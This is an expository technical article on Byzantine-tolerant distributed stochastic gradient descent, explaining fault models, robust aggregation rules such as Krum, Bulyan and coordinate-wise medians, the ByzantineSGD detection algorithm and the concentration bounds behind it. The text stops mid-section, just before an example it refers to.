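# Byzantine-tolerant distributed stochastic gradient descent: detecting bad workers and robust aggregation

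## Training with workers that may send anything

Byzantine-tolerant distributed stochastic gradient descent is a family of methods for training one machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may return wrong results, by accident or by design. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the procedure at the core of most machine learning. It adjusts the model's d parameters, which form a vector x, to lower an objective function f(x) that measures how badly the model performs, averaged over all the data it might be given. The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction in which f rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers f. Computing the exact gradient would require every data point, so SGD estimates it from one random sample or a small batch. The estimate is correct on average but has a random error each time.

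In the distributed version a server keeps the parameters and m workers compute gradients. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the usual round:

1. The server broadcasts the current parameters x_t to all workers.
2. Each worker i draws a sample, computes a stochastic gradient g_i at x_t and sends it back.
3. The server averages the m vectors.
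4. The server takes a step, x_{t+1} = x_t − η · (average), where η is the step size.

Extra workers help because their errors are independent and partly cancel: averaging m honest gradients divides the variance of the error by m.

### One bad worker is enough

Suppose that workers 1 to m − 1 are honest and that worker m wants the average to equal some vector u of its own choosing. It sends

g_m = m·u − (g_1 + … + g_{m−1}),

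and the server then computes

(1/m)(g_1 + … + g_{m−1} + g_m) = (1/m)(m·u) = u.

Blanchard and colleagues prove the same for every weighted sum with non-zero weights. The server could cancel the attack by giving the bad worker a weight of zero, but it would have to know which worker is bad. Chen, Su and Xu (2017) state in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* that averaging a random subset of the workers does not help either, because the attacker in their model also knows the server's random choices.

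A bad worker needs to know the other workers' gradients to fully control the average, but it can wreck the model without that knowledge by sending enormous random numbers. Discarding vectors of implausible size is not a sufficient defense. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, report that a few bad machines can do significant damage with messages of moderate size.

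### The Byzantine fault model

The name "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) imagined a group of generals who must reach a common decision although some may be traitors. Lamport later explained that he used a story because stories attract attention, and that his first title was about Albanian generals until a colleague pointed out that Albanians outside Albania might object. The three researchers had already introduced such faults, without the name, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*.

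Lamport and colleagues proved that, with ordinary messages, the generals can reach agreement only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal, which is a stricter requirement than any in distributed SGD. Agreement is difficult because a traitor can tell one general "attack" and another "retreat". A trusted server removes that difficulty because each worker reports only to the server and every worker receives the same parameters back.

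In distributed SGD, a Byzantine worker may send any vector in any round. It may know the algorithm and the honest workers' gradients, and it may collude with other Byzantine workers. Of the m workers, b are Byzantine, a fraction α = b/m. The model also assumes, as *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning* (2023) sets out, that the server is honest and that Byzantine workers cannot corrupt other workers, falsify their messages or block them. A Byzantine worker gains little by sending nothing. In Blanchard and colleagues' version, the server records a zero vector for any worker that does so.

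Papers differ on whether the same workers stay bad throughout training. Chen and colleagues let the attacker pick a new set of workers every round, while Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, assume a fixed set. Any method that relies on workers' past behavior needs the set to be fixed, since a worker's record is of little use if the bad workers change every round.

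The fraction α must be below one half if the server has no trusted data of its own. For example, consider a model with a single parameter and two equal groups of workers. Workers in group A always report the gradient x + 1, which is correct if f(x) = ½(x + 1)² and the best parameter is −1. Workers in group B always report x − 1, which is correct if f(x) = ½(x − 1)² and the best parameter is +1. The server receives the same messages whether A or B is the honest group, so any answer it gives is at least 1 away from the best parameter in one of the two cases, however many rounds it runs. A bad majority is no easier to handle, because the extra bad workers can imitate honest ones.

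A worker may behave this way because of a fault or an attack. Yin and colleagues list crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable communication channels as causes. Federated learning adds a further risk because training runs on the data owners' own phones and computers, which the operator does not control. Chen and colleagues note that an outsider can reprogram these devices. The definition does not distinguish broken workers from malicious ones, and a guarantee that holds for every possible vector covers both.

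Data poisoning, in which a bad worker follows the protocol but trains on corrupted data, is a milder threat than arbitrary gradients. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove that it can do equal harm in one convex setting, personalised federated learning, where each user keeps their own model beside the shared one. There, an attacker can turn any gradient attack that settles down over time into a poisoned dataset with the same effect. The result addresses a complaint they acknowledge, that arbitrary gradients are unrealistic when trusted organisations own most of the machines.

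Poisoning and Byzantine faults are not equivalent in every respect. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) studies how much the trained model's loss can change when one honest data point changes, which limits the gap between performance on training data and on new data. Under poisoning, bad workers increase this quantity by an amount of order b/(m − b). Under Byzantine faults, for a leading robust method and with at least a third of the workers bad, the increase is at least of order √(b/(m − 2b)). As b approaches m/2, the first expression approaches 1 while the second grows without limit. Protection against Byzantine workers therefore also covers poisoned data, but an operator who faces only poisoned data may be using stronger protection than necessary.

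Early work on Byzantine SGD also assumes that all honest workers draw their samples from the same distribution. Without this assumption, honest workers can have different objectives. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (Liu, 2021) describes a result by Su and Vaidya that when every participant has its own objective, no algorithm can in general minimize the average of the honest participants' objectives.

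### What counts as success

How well a method can do depends on the shape of f. A function is convex if its graph never falls below any of its tangents:

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ for all x and y,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. Such a function is a bowl, possibly with a flat bottom, and any local minimum is also a global one. It is strongly convex with constant μ > 0 if the inequality still holds after one adds (μ/2)‖y − x‖² to the right-hand side. The bowl then curves upward everywhere at least as sharply as a certain parabola, and it has a single lowest point. The objectives of deep neural networks are non-convex, with many valleys and with flat places that are not minima.

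For convex problems the goal is a point x with f(x) − f(x*) ≤ ε, where x* is a minimiser and ε is the accuracy sought. In non-convex problems nobody can promise this in general, so researchers settle for less. The modest goal is a small gradient norm, ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε, which means that the ground is almost level at x. (Karimireddy and colleagues instead require the expected squared norm to be at most ε, so the same letter stands for a different accuracy in their bounds.)

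A point where the gradient is zero may not be a local minimum. The function f(x, y) = x² − y² has a zero gradient at the origin but decreases in both directions along the y-axis, so the origin is a saddle point. To exclude such points, Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, aim for an approximate local minimum, where the gradient norm is at most ε and every eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives is at least −√ε. The saddle point above has an eigenvalue of −2, so it fails this test when ε is small.

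### Why noise and bias separate over time

Honest gradients are noisy, so a single odd vector doesn't prove that its sender is bad. The evidence improves over many rounds, as it does when testing whether a coin is biased. If heads scores +1 and tails scores −1, the total after T fair tosses has an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of √T, because most of the heads and tails cancel. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time averages 0.1 per toss, so its expected total is 0.1·T, which grows faster than √T.

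| Tosses T | Typical size of the noise, √T | Contribution of the bias, 0.1·T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The bias can't be detected in a single toss. After a hundred tosses its effect is as large as the noise, and after ten thousand it is obvious. In general, the effect of a bias of size δ becomes as large as the noise after about 1/δ² tosses.

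A concentration inequality bounds the probability that a sum of random terms strays far from its expected value. For the fair coin, Hoeffding's inequality says that the total after T flips is more than c√T from zero with probability at most 2·exp(−c²/2). With T = 10,000 and c = 4, the total strays beyond 400 in fewer than one run in a thousand. The total for the coin with a 0.1 bias will be near 1,000.

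The same reasoning applies to gradients, even though the errors in different rounds are not independent, because the server chooses each new x after seeing the earlier gradients. Each error still averages zero given everything that came before, which makes the running total a martingale, and that is enough for a bound of the same form. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, conclude that an honest worker's average gradient over T rounds stays within about 1/√T of the average true gradient. Its summed error therefore stays within about √T. A worker that pushes steadily in one direction will eventually exceed that bound, and one that stays within it can add a total error of only about √T.

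These bounds need some limit on the noise in honest gradients. Alistarh and colleagues assume that every honest gradient always lies within a distance V of the true one, while Karimireddy and colleagues assume only that the variance is at most σ². The second assumption is weaker and more realistic. Gaussian noise, for example, satisfies it but violates the first, because a Gaussian variable can take any value.

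### Samples, rounds and server work

Comparisons between methods easily go wrong when they confuse sample complexity with time complexity. Sample complexity is the number of data samples each worker must draw to reach accuracy ε, and time complexity is the number of rounds T multiplied by the work per round. In Alistarh and colleagues' method, each worker draws one fresh sample and computes one gradient per round, so both equal T. In Yin and colleagues' method, each worker holds n samples from the start and goes through all of them in every round, so the sample complexity is n and the time complexity is nT gradient computations.

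As an example with invented figures, a method of the first kind that runs for 10,000 rounds uses 10,000 samples and 10,000 gradient computations per worker. A method of the second kind with n = 10,000 and 100 rounds uses the same number of samples and a million gradient computations per worker, but a hundredth of the communication. The better choice depends on the hardware. Chen and colleagues chose full passes over the local data because they had phones on slow connections in mind, and they cited measurements in which SGD needed 10 to 100 times as much communication as ordinary gradient descent.

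The server's own work, counted separately, depends on the aggregation rule. Averaging takes on the order of md operations, while comparing every pair of vectors takes on the order of m²d, which is a thousand times more for a thousand workers.

### Two kinds of defence

Detection means judging individual workers and excluding those found bad. The server keeps a running record for each worker, typically the sum of its past gradients, and checks whether it has drifted further than honest noise would explain. This works because over T steps the noise in the sum grows only as √T, while a consistent bias grows as T. Since the server does not know the true gradient, it compares the workers' records with one another, assuming that those of the honest majority lie close together. It then averages the gradients of the remaining workers.

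Robust aggregation keeps every worker and replaces the average with a function that bad vectors can move only a little. Suppose four honest workers report 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for some coordinate and a Byzantine worker reports 1,000. The average is 200.84 and the median is 1.1. Whatever the fifth worker sends, the median stays between 1.0 and 1.1. Statisticians measure this by the breakdown point, the fraction of corrupted inputs that can make the output arbitrarily bad. It is zero for the average and one half for the median (Feng, Xu and Mannor, 2014, *Distributed Robust Learning*). A high breakdown point is not enough by itself, since a server that always outputs zero is immune to Byzantine workers but learns nothing, as Yin and colleagues observe. An aggregation rule must also stay close to the honest average.

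### The order of events

Detection did not come first. The main steps were these:

- **September 2014:** Feng and colleagues have each machine solve the whole problem on its own share of the data, then combine the final estimates once, through their geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all of them). This is robust distributed learning, but not yet SGD.
- **March 2017:** Blanchard and colleagues publish Krum, an aggregation rule for SGD that selects one worker's vector by its closeness to others.
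- **May 2017:** Chen and colleagues apply the geometric median to gradients, after first averaging them in groups.
- **6 March 2018:** Yin and colleagues analyse the median and the trimmed mean, taken coordinate by coordinate.
- **23 March 2018:** Alistarh and colleagues publish ByzantineSGD, the first detection method with optimal sample cost for convex problems, up to logarithmic factors and lower-order terms. They describe Yin and colleagues' work as concurrent and independent, and discuss Krum as an earlier approach.
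- **2019:** Baruch and colleagues, and separately Xie and colleagues, show that attackers can defeat the popular aggregation rules with small pushes hidden inside the gradient noise.
- **September 2020:** Allen-Zhu and colleagues extend detection to non-convex problems with SafeguardSGD.
- **December 2020:** Karimireddy and colleagues release their work on worker momentum and centered clipping, which brings the workers' past gradients into robust aggregation.

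## Krum and median rules, which look at one round at a time

The aggregation rules of 2017 and 2018 are memoryless, meaning that the server combines the m vectors of the current round and keeps nothing for the next. These rules therefore work even if the set of bad workers changes every round. However, the server can only compare vectors within one round, where honest vectors already differ because of noise. The size of that noise limits every guarantee in this section.

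### Krum

Two Byzantine workers can defeat the first rule Blanchard and colleagues considered, which outputs whichever worker's vector has the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose five honest workers send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, one Byzantine worker sends 100, and a second sends 17.62, which is the mean of all seven numbers. The mean always minimises the total squared distance, so the server picks 17.62. The server could resist this attack by examining every subset of m − b vectors and keeping the most compact one, but the number of subsets grows exponentially.

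Krum, which takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire, ignores distant vectors when it compares distances. Given an upper limit b on the number of Byzantine workers, the server does the following:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of vectors.
2. For each worker i, it adds up the squared distances from g_i to the m − b − 2 nearest other vectors. The sum is the worker's score.
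3. It outputs the vector with the lowest score. In a tie, the worker with the smallest identifier wins.

If one Byzantine worker sends 10 alongside the same five honest numbers, then m = 6 and b = 1, so each score covers three neighbours.

| Number sent | Squared distances to the three nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09, 0.16, 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 1.1 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 | 0.21 |
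| 1.3 | 0.04, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 1.6 | 0.09, 0.25, 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 10 (Byzantine) | 70.56, 75.69, 79.21 | 225.46 |

Krum outputs 1.0, while the honest average is 1.14 and the average of all six is 2.62. In the earlier example with two colluding workers, 17.62 would score almost 800, which is too high for Krum to select it.

Krum can still select a Byzantine worker. If that worker sends 0.85 instead of 10, its score is 0.1075, just below the 0.1125 of the worker that sent 1.1. But it must stay close to the honest numbers to be selected, and the proof of Krum's resilience uses this fact. An honest vector has m − b − 2 neighbours, which leaves b + 1 vectors outside its neighbourhood, and at least one of those is honest. So each of its neighbours, Byzantine or not, is at least as close to it as some honest vector. A selected Byzantine vector has a score no higher than any honest vector's,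 which limits its distance from the honest vectors in terms of the distances among them. The argument needs the selected vector to have at least one honest neighbour. Since up to b of its m − b − 2 neighbours may be Byzantine, Krum requires 2b + 2 < m. With 100 workers, b can be at most 48.

Blanchard and colleagues call a rule F resilient if it meets two conditions. Its expected output must point roughly along the true gradient,

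⟨E[F], ∇f(x)⟩ ≥ (1 − sin θ)·‖∇f(x)‖² > 0 for some angle θ below 90°,

and the second, third and fourth moments of its output must stay within limits set by the moments of an honest gradient. They assume that honest gradients are independent and correct on average. Krum is then resilient if 2b + 2 < m and

η·σ < ‖∇f(x)‖, where η² = 2·(m − b + [b(m − b − 2) + b²(m − b − 1)] / (m − 2b − 2)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of a whole honest gradient. Blanchard and colleagues write it as √d times the noise per coordinate, which shows that the condition gets harder to satisfy as models grow.

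For 100 workers of which 10 are bad, the factor η is about 21, so the true gradient must be at least about 21 times as long as the typical error of one worker. For a fixed fraction α of bad workers, η grows in proportion to the number of workers m, so adding workers makes the condition harder to meet, whereas with plain averaging it always helps.

This is why Krum needs large batches. Averaging B samples divides a worker's σ by √B. If the noise in a one-sample gradient is as large as the true gradient, each of the 100 workers needs about 430 samples per round. Once the true gradient has shrunk to a tenth of that noise, each needs about 43,000. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether a smaller η would work. Near a minimum, the true gradient vanishes but the noise usually does not, so the condition eventually fails at any fixed batch size.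 They therefore interpret their convergence theorem as guaranteeing that training reaches an "almost flat" region where ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ η·σ. Inside that region, Byzantine workers can use the noise to bias the server's choice.

In each round, the server takes on the order of m²d steps to compute the distances and m² log m to sort them, for a total of order m²(d + log m). This total grows linearly with d, which matters when d is in the millions or more. An older family of agreement algorithms for vectors takes on the order of m^d steps at each worker.

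Krum also loses most of the benefit of parallel work. Its output is one worker's vector, about as noisy as a single gradient, whereas averaging m honest vectors would divide the variance by m. One NIPS reviewer of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of the paper, complained that Krum lagged far behind averaging when no worker was Byzantine and showed its advantage only when a third of the workers were. The reviewer could not think of a real case with that many bad workers and voted against the paper. Two of the three reviewers also objected that the experiments used datasets small enough for a single machine.

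### Multi-Krum and Bulyan

Multi-Krum recovers some of the lost speed by averaging the q best vectors instead of taking one. Blanchard and colleagues proposed running Krum q times and removing the winner each time, which multiplies the server's work by q. A faster version computes the scores once and takes the q lowest, but they had no proof that it was resilient. El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2019) proved this for q up to m − b − 2 in *Fast and Secure Distributed Learning in High Dimension*. They argue that the selected vectors all lie, in expectation, in a cone around the true gradient, and because a cone is convex, their average lies in it too. If no worker is actually Byzantine, Multi-Krum runs at about q/m of the speed of averaging. With 100 workers and b = 1, q can be as high as 97, which gives 97%. In the example with six numbers, q = 3 gives the average of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, or 1.13, which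 is much closer to the honest average than Krum's 1.0.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave Multi-Krum its first proven robustness coefficient. The coefficient κ bounds a rule's squared error by the spread of the honest vectors. Bareilles and colleagues look for the smallest value that always works, which they call κ*. It is the worst case, over all possible vectors and all choices of the honest set, of

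(squared distance from the output to the honest average) / (mean squared distance of the honest vectors from their average).

No rule can have a κ* below b/(m − 2b). For Krum they prove an upper bound of (√2 + 1)²·(m − b)/(m − 2b), which lowers the constant in the previous bound only from 6 to 5.83. The bounds for Multi-Krum are lower. With m = 100 and b = 10, their formulas give these values:

| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
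|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.125 | no general limit |
| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |
| Multi-Krum with q = 90 | 0.50 | 2.62 |

The two ranges overlap, so the result does not prove that Multi-Krum is better here, though it is consistent with Bareilles and colleagues' finding that practitioners prefer Multi-Krum. The difference is clearer when very few workers are bad. Krum's κ* then stays near 1 or above, because a single vector is a noisy estimate of the average even without an attack. For Multi-Krum, the lower bound falls to zero but the upper bound falls only to 1, and the true value could be anywhere between. When few workers are Byzantine, increasing q lowers the upper bound only once q exceeds about 17% of the workers.

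Bareilles and colleagues describe this as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. This is true for the coefficient, but El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui had proved the older, angle-based property seven years earlier. The new version also scores each vector using one more neighbour than the original Krum, and its proof needs only 2b < m. Blanchard and colleagues had left open whether their stricter requirement was necessary.

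Bulyan addresses a different weakness, identified in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018). Krum measures distance over all coordinates together. If each coordinate of an honest gradient has noise of size s, two honest vectors are typically a distance of order s√d apart. A Byzantine worker can therefore add an error of order s√d to one coordinate, send ordinary values in the rest, and be no more unusual in distance than an honest worker. In a model with a million parameters, this error is about a thousand times the normal noise in that coordinate. Training may still converge, but to a bad solution that the attacker prefers.

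Bulyan first selects q vectors with a rule such as Krum. Then, in each coordinate separately, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the q − 2b values closest to it. This excludes an extreme value in one coordinate even if the rest of its vector looks normal. El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui define this stronger protection as keeping every coordinate of the output within order 1/√d of some honest worker's value. Bulyan requires m ≥ 4b + 3, so fewer than a quarter of the workers may be bad, and the server's computation is of order m²d. Bulyan also slows training when there is no attack. To reduce this slowdown, El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui combined it with Multi-Krum.

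### The geometric median of means

The geometric median of a set of vectors y_i is the point y that minimises the sum of distances Σ‖y − y_i‖. Minimising the sum of squared distances instead gives the ordinary average. A vector's pull on the average grows with its distance, so one remote vector can move the average anywhere, whereas every vector pulls on the geometric median with the same strength however far away it is. If more than half of the vectors lie within a ball, the geometric median lies within a fixed multiple of the ball's radius of its centre, and the multiple depends on the size of the majority.

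In Chen and colleagues' method, the server divides the m gradients into k groups, averages each group, and takes an ordinary gradient step using the geometric median of the k averages. Averaging reduces noise, but a single Byzantine worker can ruin its whole group's average. Most groups must therefore be clean, and k must be somewhat larger than 2b. With 100 workers and b = 10, the server could form 25 groups of four. The bad workers would spoil at most ten groups, and each clean average would have half the noise of a single worker's gradient. With k = 1 the method is plain averaging, and with k = m it is the geometric median of the individual gradients. The server has to know b to choose k well. Yin and colleagues point out that the method fails if every group contains one Byzantine worker.

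The method can tolerate any α below one half by a fixed margin. Chen and colleagues assume that f is strongly convex with a gradient that changes at a limited rate, and that the noise has light tails, so that very large errors are exponentially rare. Let N be the total number of samples. After a number of rounds of order log N, the distance to the best parameters is of order

max{√(db/N), √(d/N)}.

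Without faults, the best possible error is of order √(d/N), so the protection increases the error by at most a factor of √b. Over the whole run, each worker does work of order (N/m)·d·log N and the server does work of order md + bd·log³N. The logarithmic factor arises because the server can only approximate the geometric median.

Each worker computes its gradient on all its local data in every round, for a reason that applies to memoryless rules in general. A server that keeps no record of earlier rounds cannot combine evidence from many rounds to distinguish a steady bias from noise. It can only reduce the noise within each round, and halving the noise takes four times as many samples.

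### The median and trimmed mean of each coordinate

Yin and colleagues treat each of the d coordinates as a separate list of m numbers. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each list. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean removes the largest fraction β and the smallest fraction β of each list and averages the rest, where β must be at least α and below one half. The output usually mixes values from different workers, so it need not equal any vector that a worker sent. Neither rule compares pairs of vectors, so the server avoids Krum's m²d operations.

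For the six numbers in the Krum example, the rules give the following results:

| Rule | Output |
|---|---|
| Average of the five honest numbers (the target) | 1.14 |
| Average of all six | 2.62 |
| Krum | 1.00 |
| Multi-Krum with q = 3 | 1.13 |
| Geometric median of means, three consecutive pairs | 1.20 |
| Median | 1.20 |
| Trimmed mean, one number removed at each end | 1.25 |

The two coordinate-wise rules need different assumptions about noise. For the median, Yin and colleagues assume honest gradients have bounded variance and each coordinate has bounded absolute skewness, E|X − E[X]|³ / Var(X)^{3/2}. Absolute skewness is large when rare, very large errors account for much of the variation. For the trimmed mean, they assume each coordinate is sub-exponential, a stronger condition that bounds all moments.

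With n samples at each worker, and leaving out the dependence on d and logarithmic factors, the errors for a strongly convex f are:

- median: α/√n + 1/√(nm) + 1/n
- trimmed mean, with β proportional to α: α/√n + 1/√(nm)

The first term comes from the bad workers, and the second is the ordinary error of learning from nm samples. Yin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid either term, no matter how much the workers communicate. The geometric median of means has √α/√n in place of α/√n, which is ten times larger when 1% of the workers are bad. The same rates apply to the gap in f for convex functions and to the gradient norm for non-convex ones. These results again assume that workers compute full local gradients in every round. The comparison with ByzantineSGD covers how much computation this requires in convex problems.

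The median has an extra 1/n term because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. Averaging n samples before taking the median shrinks this difference. With m = 100, α = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the three terms are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0001, so the last hardly matters. With n = 25 they are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04, so the last is the largest. The median is therefore optimal only when n is at least of the order of m. It does have the advantage of needing no estimate of α, while a trimmed mean loses accuracy if β is set too high.

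Both rules are weakest in high dimensions. One condition of the theorem for the median is that √(d·log(…)/(m(1 − α))) stay below one half, so the number of workers must exceed four times the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithm, which no large neural network satisfies. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such requirement, but its error bound grows in proportion to d. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes both rules as simple, fast and good in low dimensions, but with a suboptimal dependence on d. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), if one assumes only that the variance in every direction is at most some v², the coordinate-wise rules must have an error of order v√(αd), while the best estimators achieve v√α, which is smaller by a factor of a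 thousand for a million parameters.

Both rules did well in a small test. Yin and colleagues split MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits among 40 workers and trained a logistic regression model. Two workers were Byzantine and computed their gradients on false labels, replacing each digit y with 9 − y.

| Aggregation | Byzantine workers | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 of 40 | 88.0% |
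| Average | 2 of 40 | 76.8% |
| Median | 2 of 40 | 87.2% |
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.05 | 2 of 40 | 86.9% |

This attack is mild, since the bad workers do not adapt to the rule, as later attackers did.

Yin and colleagues also tried a version with one round of communication, where each worker solves the whole problem on its own data and the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the solutions. For quadratic losses, they prove the same error rate for this version as for the median with many rounds.

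### Failure without an attacker

Karimireddy and colleagues showed that several of these rules can fail even when every worker is honest and draws from the same data. They call the rules "middle-seekers" because the rules estimate the centre of the vectors and discard the tails, which may contain information needed for the average.

Their simplest example is noise that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its true mean is 0. As the number of workers grows, the average approaches 0, but with an odd number of workers, Krum, Bulyan and the median always return +1 or −1. By symmetry, their outputs still average to 0 over many rounds, so the example shows a complete loss of parallel speed-up but no persistent bias. Asymmetric noise does produce a bias. If the noise is +3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, its mean is also 0, but with many workers the median is almost always −1.

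Their second distribution is continuous and has a single peak, with density 3x⁻⁴ for x ≥ 1 and zero elsewhere. Its mean is 1.5, its variance is 0.75 and its median is 2^{1/3}, about 1.26. A server that takes the median of single-sample gradients therefore ends up about 0.24 too low, and adding workers only reduces the spread around that wrong value. The theorem of Yin and colleagues does not apply here, because its assumptions exclude this distribution's infinite third moment. Ordinary SGD, however, needs only finite variance, which this distribution has. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that SGD converges on some simple convex problems with bounded variance where Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median do not reach the optimum with any number of workers.

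Karimireddy and colleagues also produced the failure on real data. They made an unbalanced version of MNIST in which each class had half as many examples as the one before, and divided it among 16 honest workers that each used one image per round. Gradients from images of the same class resemble each other, and in a typical round about 12 of the 16 came from the two most common classes. Krum and the two kinds of median stopped near 75% accuracy. The two most common classes made up 75% of the data, so the models had learned to recognize only those classes. The trimmed mean and centered clipping, the rule they proposed, avoided this failure because both let the rarer gradients contribute.

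Karimireddy and colleagues accept that the median or Krum may be good enough for standard image recognition with large batches, because the noise is then nearly Gaussian and a Gaussian's median equals its mean. The MNIST test by Yin and colleagues was such a case. Each worker computed its gradient on 1,500 images, and the median lost less than one percentage point. Karimireddy and colleagues advise caution with small batches, which tend to produce noise with several peaks, and with unbalanced datasets or language tasks, where very large errors are more common.

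## ByzantineSGD, which detects bad workers in convex problems

ByzantineSGD, the algorithm of Alistarh and colleagues, still uses a plain average but leaves out workers it has excluded, so it avoids the bias that skewed noise causes in the median and Krum. The server decides which workers to exclude based on what each has sent since the start of training.

The objective f must be convex, although the loss on a single sample need not be. The server starts at x_1 and searches only within a distance D of it, and x* denotes the best point in that ball. This restriction adds little to the assumptions of ordinary SGD, whose theory already requires an upper bound on the distance from x_1 to x* to set the step size. Every gradient from an honest worker lies within V of the true gradient.

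### One round of the algorithm

The server keeps two running totals for each worker i. After t rounds they are

B_i = g_{1,i} + … + g_{t,i}

A_i = ⟨g_{1,i}, x_1 − x_1⟩ + … + ⟨g_{t,i}, x_t − x_1⟩

B_i is a vector with d entries. A_i is a single number that records how strongly the worker's gradients have pointed along the model's displacement from its starting point. A round then runs as follows:

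1. The server broadcasts x_t. Each honest worker draws one fresh sample and returns one gradient.
2. The server updates A_i and B_i for every worker.
3. It finds the median of the A_i, a "vector median" of the B_i, and a vector median of the gradients from this round.
4. It permanently removes every worker that breaks one of the three limits in the table below.
5. It adds up the gradients of the remaining workers, divides by m and takes a step of size η against the result. If the step leaves the ball, the server moves to the nearest point inside.

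After T rounds the server outputs the average of the points it has visited.

| Quantity | Largest allowed distance from its median | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| This round's gradient | 4V | Large errors in a single round |
| B_i | 4V√(T·C) | Small errors that keep pointing the same way |
| A_i | 4DV√(T·C) | Small errors that turn as the model moves |

Here C = log(16mT/δ), where log is the natural logarithm and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C grows only logarithmically with the number of workers, so going from 10 workers to 1,000 raises the limits by about 11% when T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01.

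In step 5 the server divides by m even after expelling workers, so its gradient steps become slightly shorter. It also still computes the medians over all m workers, including the expelled ones, which is safe because honest workers are a majority of the original m.

None of the three checks uses the number of bad workers b, which Krum and the geometric median of means both need. They work as long as b is below m/2. However, the best step size depends on α.

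### The vector median

Vectors have no natural order, so the server cannot sort them and take the middle one. ByzantineSGD therefore defines a vector median more loosely, as any worker's vector that lies within a fixed radius of more than half of all workers' vectors, counting itself. The radius is 2V for the gradients of a single round, since two honest gradients can each be V away from the true one in opposite directions. The radius for the B_i is 4V√(T·C).

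In the Krum example, the honest workers sent 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, and the Byzantine worker sent 10. If V is 0.5, the radius is 1.0 and only the five honest numbers qualify as the median. The server may pick 0.7 or 1.6, which are poor estimates of the honest average, 1.14. This does little harm because the server uses the median only to find outliers and never steps along it. The server expels the Byzantine worker at once, because 10 is more than 4V = 2 away from every number that qualifies.

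This kind of median also takes little computation to find. The server picks a worker at random and counts how many others lie within the radius. Every honest worker qualifies, so each pick succeeds with probability above one half, and Alistarh and colleagues note that two picks are enough on average. Each pick requires m distance computations, so finding the median takes on the order of md operations, compared with m²d for Krum. But the server must store a sum as large as the model for each worker.

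### Pinelis's inequality, which sets the limits

The limits must be wide enough that an honest worker almost never exceeds them. Hoeffding's inequality for coin tosses bounds sums of numbers, but B_i is a sum of vectors. Applying the inequality to each of the d coordinates separately could give a bound on the length of the sum that is √d times too large, which is a factor of a thousand for a million parameters.

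Pinelis (2012), in *Optimum Bounds for the Distributions of Martingales in Banach Spaces*, a paper that first appeared in 1994, proved a bound without any such factor. Let X_1, …, X_T be random vectors of length at most V, each with an average of zero given all the earlier ones. Then

P(‖X_1 + … + X_T‖ ≥ r) ≤ 2·exp(−r² / (2V²T)).

Juškevičius and Šileikis (2026), in *Concentration Inequalities for Vector-Valued Martingales*, give a short proof that explains why the dimension does not appear. They begin with Kallenberg and Sztencel's theorem that for any such random walk in a high-dimensional space, there is a walk in the plane whose step lengths and distances from the origin have the same distributions. It is therefore enough to study two dimensions.

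Suppose that the walk in the plane has reached a point v. The next step has an average of zero and a length of at most V. Juškevičius and Šileikis show that the step that spreads the distance from the origin most, in the sense the proof needs, lies along the line through v and the origin and goes outward or inward by V with equal probability. No vector walk can then do worse than a sum of T coin tosses worth ±V each. They measure the spread with the function cosh(λr) = (e^{λr} + e^{−λr})/2, for which the comparison gives

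E[cosh(λ‖X_1 + … + X_T‖)] ≤ cosh(λV)^T ≤ exp(λ²V²T/2).

Because cosh(λr) is at least e^{λr}/2, the probability that the length reaches r is at most 2·exp(−λr + λ²V²T/2). Setting λ = r/(V²T) minimizes this expression and gives Pinelis's bound. The same paper shows that the probability is at most about 4.5 times the corresponding probability for a Gaussian variable with variance V²T. In the example below, that refinement would narrow the limits by only a few per cent.

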